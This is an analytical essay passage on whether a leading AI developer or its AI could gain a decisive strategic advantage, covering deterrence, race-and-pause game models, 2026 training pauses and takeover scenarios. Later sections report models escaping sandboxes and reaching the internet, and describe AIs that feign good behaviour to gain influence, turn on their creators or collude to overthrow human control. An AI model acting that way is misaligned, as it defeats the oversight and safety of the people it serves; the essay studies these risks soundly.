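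Followers may be slow to respond, however. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found a new way to track submarines, a country might need many years to replace its fleet. It could use decoys or spread its weapons out much sooner, but these might not be enough against an unforeseen method.

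Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. The US Navy gained a similar advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. It became good at tracking them, but never good enough to make a splendid first strike possible. A fast takeoff could create a larger opportunity, but the leader's own government would still need time to test the technology, change its military plans and decide to take the risk.

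Pimpale argues that the leader might not have to attack, because the threat alone would give it enormous leverage. But its rival would have to believe the threat. The leader could prove that it knew where the rival's submarines were, but the rival would then know which weakness to fix.

Nuclear deterrence would matter even if the leader were vastly richer than its rivals. The US and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of North Korea, but Winter-Levy says they have very little power to make it give up anything it cares about. He accepts that AI might create forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons, but notes that sanctions, propaganda and hacking have a poor record against nuclear states.

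### Conquistadors, empires and the atomic bomb

Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests to argue that a very small group can take over a much larger society. By his rough guess, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's population and income, yet he ruled it within three years. Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru about a decade later, so Kokotajlo doubts that Cortés was just lucky.

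Steel, horses and guns helped Cortés conquer the Aztecs, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies, mainly from their long-standing enemy Tlaxcala. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital the year before he captured it. Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war that had probably followed another epidemic. The conquests show that a technological lead can be decisive when the other side is divided and sick, but not how large a lead would have been enough without those conditions. The Aztecs and Incas also had no way to hurt Spain, whereas a nuclear power can destroy its attacker's cities.

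The empires of the industrial era are better evidence about competition between several leaders. Kokotajlo claims that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. Alexander is right that industrial technology had no single winner. Each great power had a huge lead over most of the world, but none had a decisive strategic advantage, because each had rivals close behind. The countries furthest behind still often lost their independence.

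These cases also raise doubts about Kokotajlo's claim that a 30-year lead was decisive. In response to his point about obsolete warships, a commenter argued that whenever a new type of ship appeared, every country with good shipyards switched to it and the race began again. When Britain launched *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's.

Another commenter objected to Kokotajlo's example of the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. The commenter argued that the German army needed more fuel and better steel than the industries of 1910 could supply, so its tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before that happened and use its factories, but later conceded that the commenter might be right. A country whose AI had designed weapons decades ahead of their time could have a similar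 problem, because it would have to build and supply them with present-day industry.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 comes closest to the case Aschenbrenner has in mind, because no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not believe the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. The US also had few bombs at first and would have had to deliver them by aircraft, so it's unclear whether it could have conquered the Soviet Union.

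The US nuclear monopoly either gave the country a decisive advantage that it declined to use or was never quite decisive. A leader in AI might be less restrained. Pimpale estimates that more accurate weapons with smaller warheads could reduce the death toll of a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would make a strike easier for a government to justify.

### A company would need a government

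All the cases so far, except perhaps those of Cortés and Pizarro, involve states. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubts that a company could. If compute decides who leads, he argues, a project with more compute than everyone else combined would need such a large share of the world's spending that he would call it a coalition of states.

A commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's 30-year figure comes from large countries, which already had a good part of the world's resources. A company sent back 30 years would have better technology than anyone else, but no army, and it would need a far longer lead to make up for its small size. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller actors need bigger leads. He also thinks a decisive advantage is much more likely if a state gets involved, partly because a government can tax a whole economy to pay for a project that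 keeps its discoveries secret.

Another commenter imagined an AI that is moderately capable in general but extremely good at planning a nuclear war. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a country with a large arsenal could use it. The same is true of most of the weapons in Aschenbrenner's argument. A company might design interceptors, but it would need land, factories and a government's permission to build and launch millions of them.

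Kokotajlo replies in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a company could take over its own government by lobbying instead of fighting it. He thinks small groups often gain control of large ones, and the conquistadors partly fit this description. Cortés held the Aztec ruler Moctezuma captive and tried to govern through him, and Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. If a government came to depend on a company's AI to run its army and police, the company might not need to persuade anyone. Aschenbrenner warns that a robotic military could be perfectly obedient to a single leader, with no human soldiers left to refuse orders.

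To take power in its own country, a company would need an advantage over officials, courts, voters and domestic competitors rather than foreign armies. That might require a much smaller technological lead than winning a war would. But the leading American companies have usually been within about three months of each other, so a government that distrusted one of them could get nearly equal AI from another.

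A company that succeeded would control its country's nuclear weapons but would still face everyone else's. A US company, for example, would have the same problem with Russian and Chinese submarines that the US government had before.

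## Would rivals, governments or the leader's own caution stop it?

Any of these could stop the leader, but most ways of doing so take months or years to arrange, and most depend on outsiders knowing how far ahead it is. A government could take control of the company, rivals could combine against it or cut off its supplies, and a hostile state could sabotage it. Countries could also agree to pause, or the leader could choose to slow down.

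### If the home government steps in

Nationalising the leading project, as Bostrom expected governments to do, would keep a company from dominating its own country. But the state would then hold the lead, and its lead might be bigger than the company's was. Suppose three American companies each have 20 percent of the world's AI chips and the leading foreign company has 15 percent. If the US government merged the three, their joint project would have four times as many chips as its nearest foreign rival.

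Some people want government control for this reason. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who quote the recommendation in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that American democracy would survive the project's success. The few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as foreign armies, so a coup would be much more likely to succeed.

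A government could also leave the companies independent and regulate them. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body that would test models across the industry. But testing a model before release comes too late if the company is already using it to build a better one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains a new model, and another before its own staff use it.

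Government control, whichever form it takes, has to begin before the company gains control of the government, as Kokotajlo fears it might. After that, a law that let officials stop a training run would be of little use.

### Coalitions and embargoes

A coalition of followers makes dominance harder because the leader has to be stronger than all of them together. Katzke and Futerman's definition of a decisive military advantage requires an AI that could defeat every plausible coalition of armies and rival AI systems.

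Pooling helps followers most when chips limit research. Three followers that each had a fifth of the world's chips could together run more experiments than a leader with two fifths. But their best AI would not immediately improve, and they would have to trust each other with their most valuable secrets. Each might also do better by making a separate deal with the leader, and the leader could pull further ahead while the followers negotiated.

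An embargo needs less cooperation, but only if the countries taking part control something the leader can't replace. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so these two could do more to slow an American leader than China could, but both have strong reasons not to try. An embargo also stops only new chips, and a software intelligence explosion could run on the chips the leader already has. This is one reason even strong denial usually failed against self-reinforcing leads in RAND's simulations.

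Embargoes would matter more if the leader still had to build factories, weapons or power stations after its software had improved, because they could add years to that construction and give followers time to catch up. But governments find it hard to keep restrictions in place that long. The US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

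### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. If one state tries, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with hidden cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Because every state expects this response, none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

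Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the leader's AI can defend itself. The sabotage can succeed without destroying the project. A follower that is three months behind draws level if its attack delays the leader by three months. The threat is therefore strongest against a leader with a short lead, provided the damage lasts and the leader can't restore everything from a copy stored elsewhere.

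*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two colleagues, gives several reasons to doubt that states would carry out the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. The two leading countries, the US and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. On this point the paper cites Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

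Rendall and his colleagues still take the danger of war seriously. The US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again if it could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman add that an attacker might expect a small strike on data centres to lead only to a small war. They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

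A threat to sabotage the leader's AI development needs a line that both sides can recognise. A data centre looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or designing the next model, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. If the line is vague, the leader may cross it without expecting an attack, or its rival may attack when nothing unusual is happening. Sabotage could stop a leader, but we can't rely on the threat of it to do so.

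### A prize that makes the race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in a decisive military advantage should be afraid to race for it. They take this belief from people who favour racing, along with the assumption that states are rational and care most about survival, and do not try to show that the belief is true.

If superintelligence would make a rival's nuclear deterrent useless, the rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about its progress, or thought they might win themselves. Rivals who don't understand the stakes are not racing, so there is no need to race against them. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy would fail because a large project can be detected from its energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. And a rival that thinks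 it might win must be very close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they keep up and there is no decisive lead, but if they can't, they have a stronger reason to attack.

Losing control of an AI would be worse if it were powerful enough to provide a decisive advantage, since a system able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think only very fast progress would produce such a system, because slow progress would spread to other countries and give them time to intervene. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that such speed also makes losing control more likely.

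They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

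The result depends on the numbers. Katzke and Futerman give another example, in which a rational country races. In their example, the US thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the US does not. The US regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

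Their argument covers only states that race because they believe superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. A company could also build up a decisive lead while competing for customers, and foreign governments that didn't expect such an advantage might neither race nor attack. Rendall and his colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, and loose chip controls suggest that the US has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. Such disbelief makes war less likely, but it also means the leader would meet less resistance.

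### When would two countries pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. They call the more capable one the frontrunner and the other the laggard. Four quantities determine what the countries do:

- Δ is the capability gap. It determines the frontrunner's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).
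- W is the size of the winner's prize, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control. The outcome is worth −C to both countries, and C can be greater than 1.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less the capability gap tells us about who will win.

A country that races is faster but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. One that pauses is perfectly safe but slower. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too when

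C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal countries that both pause each have a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.50. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent and its expected payoff becomes 0.69 minus 0.12C. Racing therefore stops being worthwhile when C reaches about 1.6, the point at which losing control is about 1.6 times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

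If the prize is only 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3. Before we subtract the cost of losing control, racing now improves the payoff by 0.10 instead of 0.19, but it is just as dangerous. The country stops racing when C reaches 0.8. A smaller prize therefore widens the range of costs at which a pause is stable, meaning that neither country gains by breaking it.

The table applies the formulas to other gaps, with σ still at 0.1.

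| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Prize | Both race if C is below | Between the two thresholds | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 1.6 | Both race or both pause | 8.9 |
| 50 percent | 0.7 | 0.8 | Both race or both pause | 5.9 |
| 75 percent | 1 | 2.9 | Both race or both pause | 3.9 |
| 75 percent | 0.7 | 1.7 | Both race or both pause | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 1 | 1.0 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | 3.7 |
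| 90 percent | 0.7 | 0.4 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | 2.3 |

When the countries are level, either racing or pausing can be stable under a wide range of conditions, and which one happens depends on diplomacy. A large lead makes the leader more cautious and its rival less so. A frontrunner with a 90 percent chance of winning has little to gain from taking risks, so it pauses even when the harm it risks by racing is fairly small. The laggard races because a gamble is its only real chance of winning.

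Uncertainty about what it takes to win also helps, because it reduces the benefit of racing. If σ is 0.2, two equal countries with a prize of 1 will certainly race only if C is below 0.8, and will certainly pause if it is above 2.2.

Governments may not pause, even though extinction would surely be a greater loss than any in the table, because they may not believe that racing has a 15 percent chance of ending in loss of control. If the chance were only 5 percent, two equal countries would need a C of 2.9 rather than 1.6 before a joint pause became stable. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a pause, though they expect it to grow as more people worry about losing control. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe.

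The model leaves out several things that would matter. The two countries choose only once, and the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder. In their equations, one country still gets superintelligence when both pause, so a pause means slow and perfectly safe development. Under a complete ban, neither country would get superintelligence.

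Roussel and colleagues find that a bigger prize makes a pause harder, while Katzke and Futerman argue that it makes racing more foolish. These conclusions seem to conflict because Roussel and colleagues change the prize while holding the danger fixed. Katzke and Futerman think the two rise together, because rivals would fight to stop an AI powerful enough to win everything, and nobody could survive losing control of it. If they are right, C rises along with W and the net effect depends on which rises faster, though a government that sees the prize more clearly than the danger will still race.

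### How caution spends a lead

A leader can also slow down without an agreement. Aschenbrenner argued for building a large lead partly because the US could "cash in" some of it to make superintelligence safe. The events of 2026 give some idea of what a leader loses by slowing down.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models. It dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to how the frontrunner behaves in Roussel and colleagues' model. A company that followed this rule would slow down just as its lead was becoming dangerous to others.

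OpenAI slowed down after safety failures. In August it paused frontier training because an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September after another internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

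At the end of November, Anthropic announced another delay, this time without an accident beforehand. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, said the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He argued that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

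Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American company, and an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. Anthropic loses somewhat less than six weeks of progress, because it has continued its smaller experiments. But it has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and is moving more than 100 others, which slows it down in a way not counted in the six weeks.

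Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later writing that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a finished model reduces sales, but it need not slow the company's research much if staff can use the model in the meantime.

Anthropic is now trying out a rule that makes it wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make later models more capable. The delay is small while new models are months apart, but it would matter if research became much faster. Suppose the leader and a follower three months behind could each produce a new model every month. If only the leader waited 14 days each time, it would lose its lead in about nine months.

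Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A wait that applied to everyone would shrink the leader's capability advantage without changing its lead in time. If developers built a new model every month, each twice as capable as the last, a leader three months ahead would be eight times as capable as its follower. With a 75-day wait, each new model would take three and a half months, and the same three-month lead would make the leader only about 1.8 times as capable. Foreign developers not covered by the law could still catch up with both or overtake them.

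Tech Trenches, a blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay or the 14-day rule. Only the company knows when it meant to start training, and it decides which research counts as safety work. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October filing for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, though the evidence is much weaker than it would be for a pause that inspectors could check.

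Caution by the leader wouldn't necessarily stop the other developers either. If each of three developers had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping at a dangerous point, all three would stop only one time in eight. Otherwise, the race would continue with the least cautious developer in front. The leader's decision to stop would still keep it from dominating, and might leave the remaining developers too close together for any to dominate.

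### From one company's pause to an agreement

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei's measures fall far short of what is needed. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would have the US resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says authoritarian states must not build it first.

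An agreement between competitors to slow down might count as illegal collusion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law would avoid the problem. Amodei suggests that regulators could bar companies from training or using models above a given capability level without matching safeguards.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something similar on the day Amodei's essay appeared. They want a limit on how much smarter than people an AI may be, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. Like the software ceiling discussed earlier, this would let followers catch up if everyone obeyed it. But OpenAI did not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Its suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, is also hard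 to compare between companies because they calculate it differently.

Governments have so far made only modest commitments, and two agreements reached in September don't limit how fast anyone can develop AI. In the first, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Companies can ignore it without breaking any law, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026). In the second, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

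Pressure for something stronger has grown since Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out in September. Altman agreed with it within hours, but Trump was sceptical and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes the need to slow down. Lotz expects control of Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for new restrictions. Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast in August that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking that governments be able to slow development and coordinate the slowdown internationally. He now thinks serious domestic rules should come before a deal with China, because there is demand for them at home regardless of a deal and they would make one easier.

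A deal would also need inspections. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks less likely than it did in 2024, since the leading companies sell the same models they use in their research. Rendall and his colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors could hardly monitor. In Gan's model, even a pause that everyone obeys becomes more fragile as the follower accumulates chips.

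### Would anyone act in time?

If a lead takes several years to become decisive, most of these responses have a chance of working. Followers can build defences, suppliers can organise an embargo, and legislators can pass a law and correct it later. Governments that did nothing at first would have more opportunities to act.

If the leader can gain a decisive advantage within months, the responses that matter are those already in place. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Suppose a government finds out about a dangerous lead after two months and takes another four to respond. If the leader's research has become four times faster, by then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in two years. A regulator with the power to stop a training run could act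 within days, as could a company that had decided in advance when it would stop. No country is known to have a regulator with that power over every frontier developer.

A hidden lead is even harder to stop. Energy use and supply chains can reveal a project's size, but a software intelligence explosion could happen without any more chips, buildings or electricity. Rivals who didn't notice it would have little reason to form a coalition or threaten sabotage, and officials who test only finished products would be the last to find out. Amodei has proposed independent evaluators who would work inside each company with the same access as its employees. They could notice a sudden acceleration, but that would help only if they had the right to report it and someone had the authority to act on the report.

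Foreign governments would not get those reports without an agreement, so they would have to rely on spies. Roussel and colleagues suspect that a pause is easier to keep when countries are unsure who is ahead. Uncertainty is little help, though, if only the rivals have it and the leader knows how far ahead it is.

As Winter-Levy pointed out, rivals would notice if the leader had to build something large first. But if hacking or persuasion were enough, rivals might not see the lead until the leader used it.

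## What other outcomes could a race among several developers have?

Several developers might stay level for decades, or they might join a single project. They might lose control of their AIs, or a small group might use AI to take over a country. If any of these outcomes could last, the leading developer need not come to dominate. A temporary outcome would only delay domination, as it would if developers stayed level for ten years before one of them took over.

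### Could several developers stay level?

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes a multipolar world as one where no single actor could safely ignore the united opposition of all the others. He says the world has always been multipolar in this sense, even after the Cold War, when the US was far stronger than any other country.

This kind of parity can exist among unequal powers. Suppose one country has 40 percent of the world's military and economic power and three others have 20 percent each. The leader is twice as strong as any rival, but the three together have 60 percent. If one of them sides with the leader, the leader's side has 60 percent instead.

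Developers could stay near parity whether or not the leader changes. First place has passed between companies many times since GPT-4. In Kokotajlo's model of shared ideas, one company can stay first forever without its proportional lead growing. Followers could sustain either pattern if they kept learning from the leader's products, had enough chips to use what they learned, and could survive an attack.

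A developer could end parity by making a discovery that its rivals couldn't copy, or by keeping its best AI for its own research. War could also end parity. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, each promising to answer any attack with full force. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. The result is a catastrophic war, whether the retaliation is automatic or ordered by people who trust the report.

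Hoffman points out that a world of many powers can become a singleton, but not the reverse, so it matters how often parity is at risk. The table assumes the same risk every year.

| Chance each year that parity ends | Chance it lasts 10 years | Chance it lasts 50 years | Chance it lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent | 37 percent |
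| 5 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent | 0.6 percent |

The risk that one developer gains a decisive strategic advantage is probably highest while AI is improving quickly, because a short lead matters most then. The risk might fall substantially once every developer's technology is close to its physical limits. If developers remained at parity until then, that would refute the claim that such an advantage is inevitable. If parity ended earlier and left one developer dominant, it would only have delayed that developer's victory.

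Bales argues that a world in which no single developer dominates could still suffer a catastrophe through several smaller harms that make each other worse, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of dangerous weapons. For example, an attack on hospitals would do more damage if people had already stopped trusting official advice. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate.

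### Would AI favour one giant organisation?

Competition can also end because the competitors become one organisation. Large companies have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers, but they are hard to coordinate. If every pair of workers had to coordinate, a company of ten would have 45 pairs and a company of 1,000 would have 499,500, about 11,000 times as many.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AGI would remove most of these costs. In his view, they arise mainly because people want different things, so companies have to monitor their staff and can't rely on them to share what they know. If all the workers were copies of an AGI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, they could get honest information from each other just by asking. Companies could then grow far larger.

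Mergers between monopolies would also save money. Suppose a steel monopoly can make a tonne for $100 but charges $150. A carmaker that would gain $120 from another tonne doesn't buy it, although both companies would profit at any price between $100 and $120. If they merged, the steel division could supply the tonne at cost.

Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy. He thinks some governments might nationalise all their industries, put them under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

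In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the main problem in the large companies where he had worked was that the company's plan was too complicated to understand. He said copies of an AGI might have the same difficulty even if they all wanted the same thing. Dai replied that each division could run as a separate business, with headquarters stepping in only when there was something to gain. Shah worried that a division with no competitors could become inefficient, because the company would have nobody else to buy from. By the end of the discussion, though, he was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem.

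Shah also pointed out that an economy might run on many specialised AI services instead of one general AI, and that these services might still have conflicting aims. Dai took this as a reason to expect general AIs to replace the services.

Shah and Dai disagreed more about politics. Shah expected competition law and public opposition to keep companies from gaining too much power, so he was more worried about governments. Dai thought countries limit the size of companies partly because very large ones are inefficient. Once that inefficiency was gone, he thought, competition between countries would work against the limits. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear. Dai answered that it might survive, but with fewer resources and less bargaining power. He recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs,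 and admitted that the example was also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

Rose Hadshar of Forethought gives a more direct reason to doubt that Dai's argument implies a single winner. In the comments on *New 80k problem profile* (2025), she says that if many countries have equally good AI, each can reorganise its economy in the same way, so none need dominate. She also suspects that an economy run by one AI would be less inventive and more likely to fail everywhere at once.

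Suppose the reorganisation raises a country's output by half. A country with a quarter of world output would reach a third if it reorganised alone, but would fall back to a quarter once everyone else followed. To do better, it would need to turn its temporary advantage into faster growth. Dai quotes Carl Shulman's paper on an economy run by copies of human minds, where output might double within weeks. At that speed, one country could gain overwhelming power before others changed their laws.

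Dai's argument therefore makes it more likely that the winner, if there is one, will be a country rather than a company. The argument doesn't by itself refute the claim that the leader inevitably gains a decisive strategic advantage, and with a large enough capability gap it would support that claim.

### A joint project of governments

Governments could also combine their AI projects by agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill and Hadshar, considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over what the AGI did. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the board would have a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly intervened. It could still choose to give that power away, for example by publishing the model's weights.

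MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government could take it over. A government's own project would face pressure from other countries, which could threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips until it shared the model's weights. A joint project would be harder to pressure because it could include the whole chip supply chain, would have more military power and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

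So an alliance formed partly to prevent one country from dominating could be more likely than any one country to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. MacAskill and Hadshar still think the possibility of a world government makes a coalition of democracies more desirable, because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. They suggest a temporary arrangement that members would have to renegotiate after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

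The coalition could break up if a member that held most of the chips left with a copy of the AI. It could also fail at renegotiation if whoever controlled the data centres refused new terms. Outsiders might steal the model or attack the project. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest trying to prevent this by giving outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

If every major power joined a joint AI project and it held together, nobody would need a decisive advantage over the others, and the claim that such an advantage is inevitable would be false. But a project governed by the whole world seems unlikely, because the US would have to give up a great deal of power. If the project were limited to democracies, the winner would be a bloc instead of a company or country.

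### AI systems that gain the advantage themselves

An AI might gain a decisive advantage that its developer does not control. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways this could happen:

1. Chips improve faster than software, so whoever finds the right algorithm can suddenly run thousands or millions of AIs.
2. AIs design faster computers, think faster on them and then design even faster ones.
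3. AIs design more intelligent AIs, as in Good's intelligence explosion.
4. People automate more and more of society because it is cheaper, until AIs run most of it.

Any one of Sotala's four routes would be enough, so people would have to prevent all of them. A developer's route to dominance is more fragile, because failure at any step would stop it. If each of Sotala's routes had an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 59 percent. But the routes overlap, since a surplus of chips, for example, would make an intelligence explosion easier. The combined chance would therefore be lower for the same individual chances.

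The fourth route doesn't need a fast takeoff. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that even a sudden takeover may not require one. An AI far better than people at everything could overcome their defences, but a fairly small edge in one type of attack might also be enough if attacking is easier than defending. Defenders have to stop every attack, because the attacker needs only one to succeed.

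The AI would also have to survive its own attack. If it depended on power stations that people run, destroying human society would shut it down too. Sotala therefore thinks it would need some ability to rebuild, which becomes easier to get as people automate more infrastructure. An AI that cared about people alive today would need a less destructive method, and probably greater abilities. An AI that expected people to shut it down might attack before it was ready.

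Having several AI developers could make an early attack by an AI more likely. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala suggests that an AI might turn on its creators just to gain enough independence to protect itself from more powerful AIs, without trying to take over the world. He calls the ability to cause a catastrophe a "major strategic advantage", which requires less power than complete domination. An AI with this advantage could kill hundreds of millions of people even if it were eventually defeated.

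AIs could also act together. In a comment on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines powerful AIs forming a coalition and overthrowing human control, as people do in a coup or revolution. If three developers each had a third of the world's AI capacity, none could dominate the others, but their AIs could together control all of it. Dai has suggested that AIs might cooperate more easily than people, perhaps by merging their goals. But AIs with different goals might betray one another, and developers might use one AI to monitor another.

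If the leading developer's AI takes over, the most advanced project will still have produced the dominant power, but the people who built it will not control it. The AI that takes over could also come from a developer that was behind overall but ahead in one dangerous skill. If a coalition of AIs from many developers took over, the claim that the leader must win would be false.

### Could everyone lose control?

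People might lose control to many competing AI systems without any person, company or AI winning. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this could happen slowly. AI is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, so companies would use it to raise profits and police forces would use it to reduce complaints. At first, people would correct the results when these measures stopped matching what they wanted. Later, the systems would become too complicated for people to correct, and police AIs might keep complaints low by suppressing them. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

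Christiano also describes a sudden version, in which training might produce AIs that seek influence and behave well while that is the best way to gain it. A war or natural disaster might then cause some automated systems to fail, and those failures would cause others. Once people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking AIs would have little reason to keep cooperating. The change might even be bloodless if military leaders gave an order and nobody carried it out.

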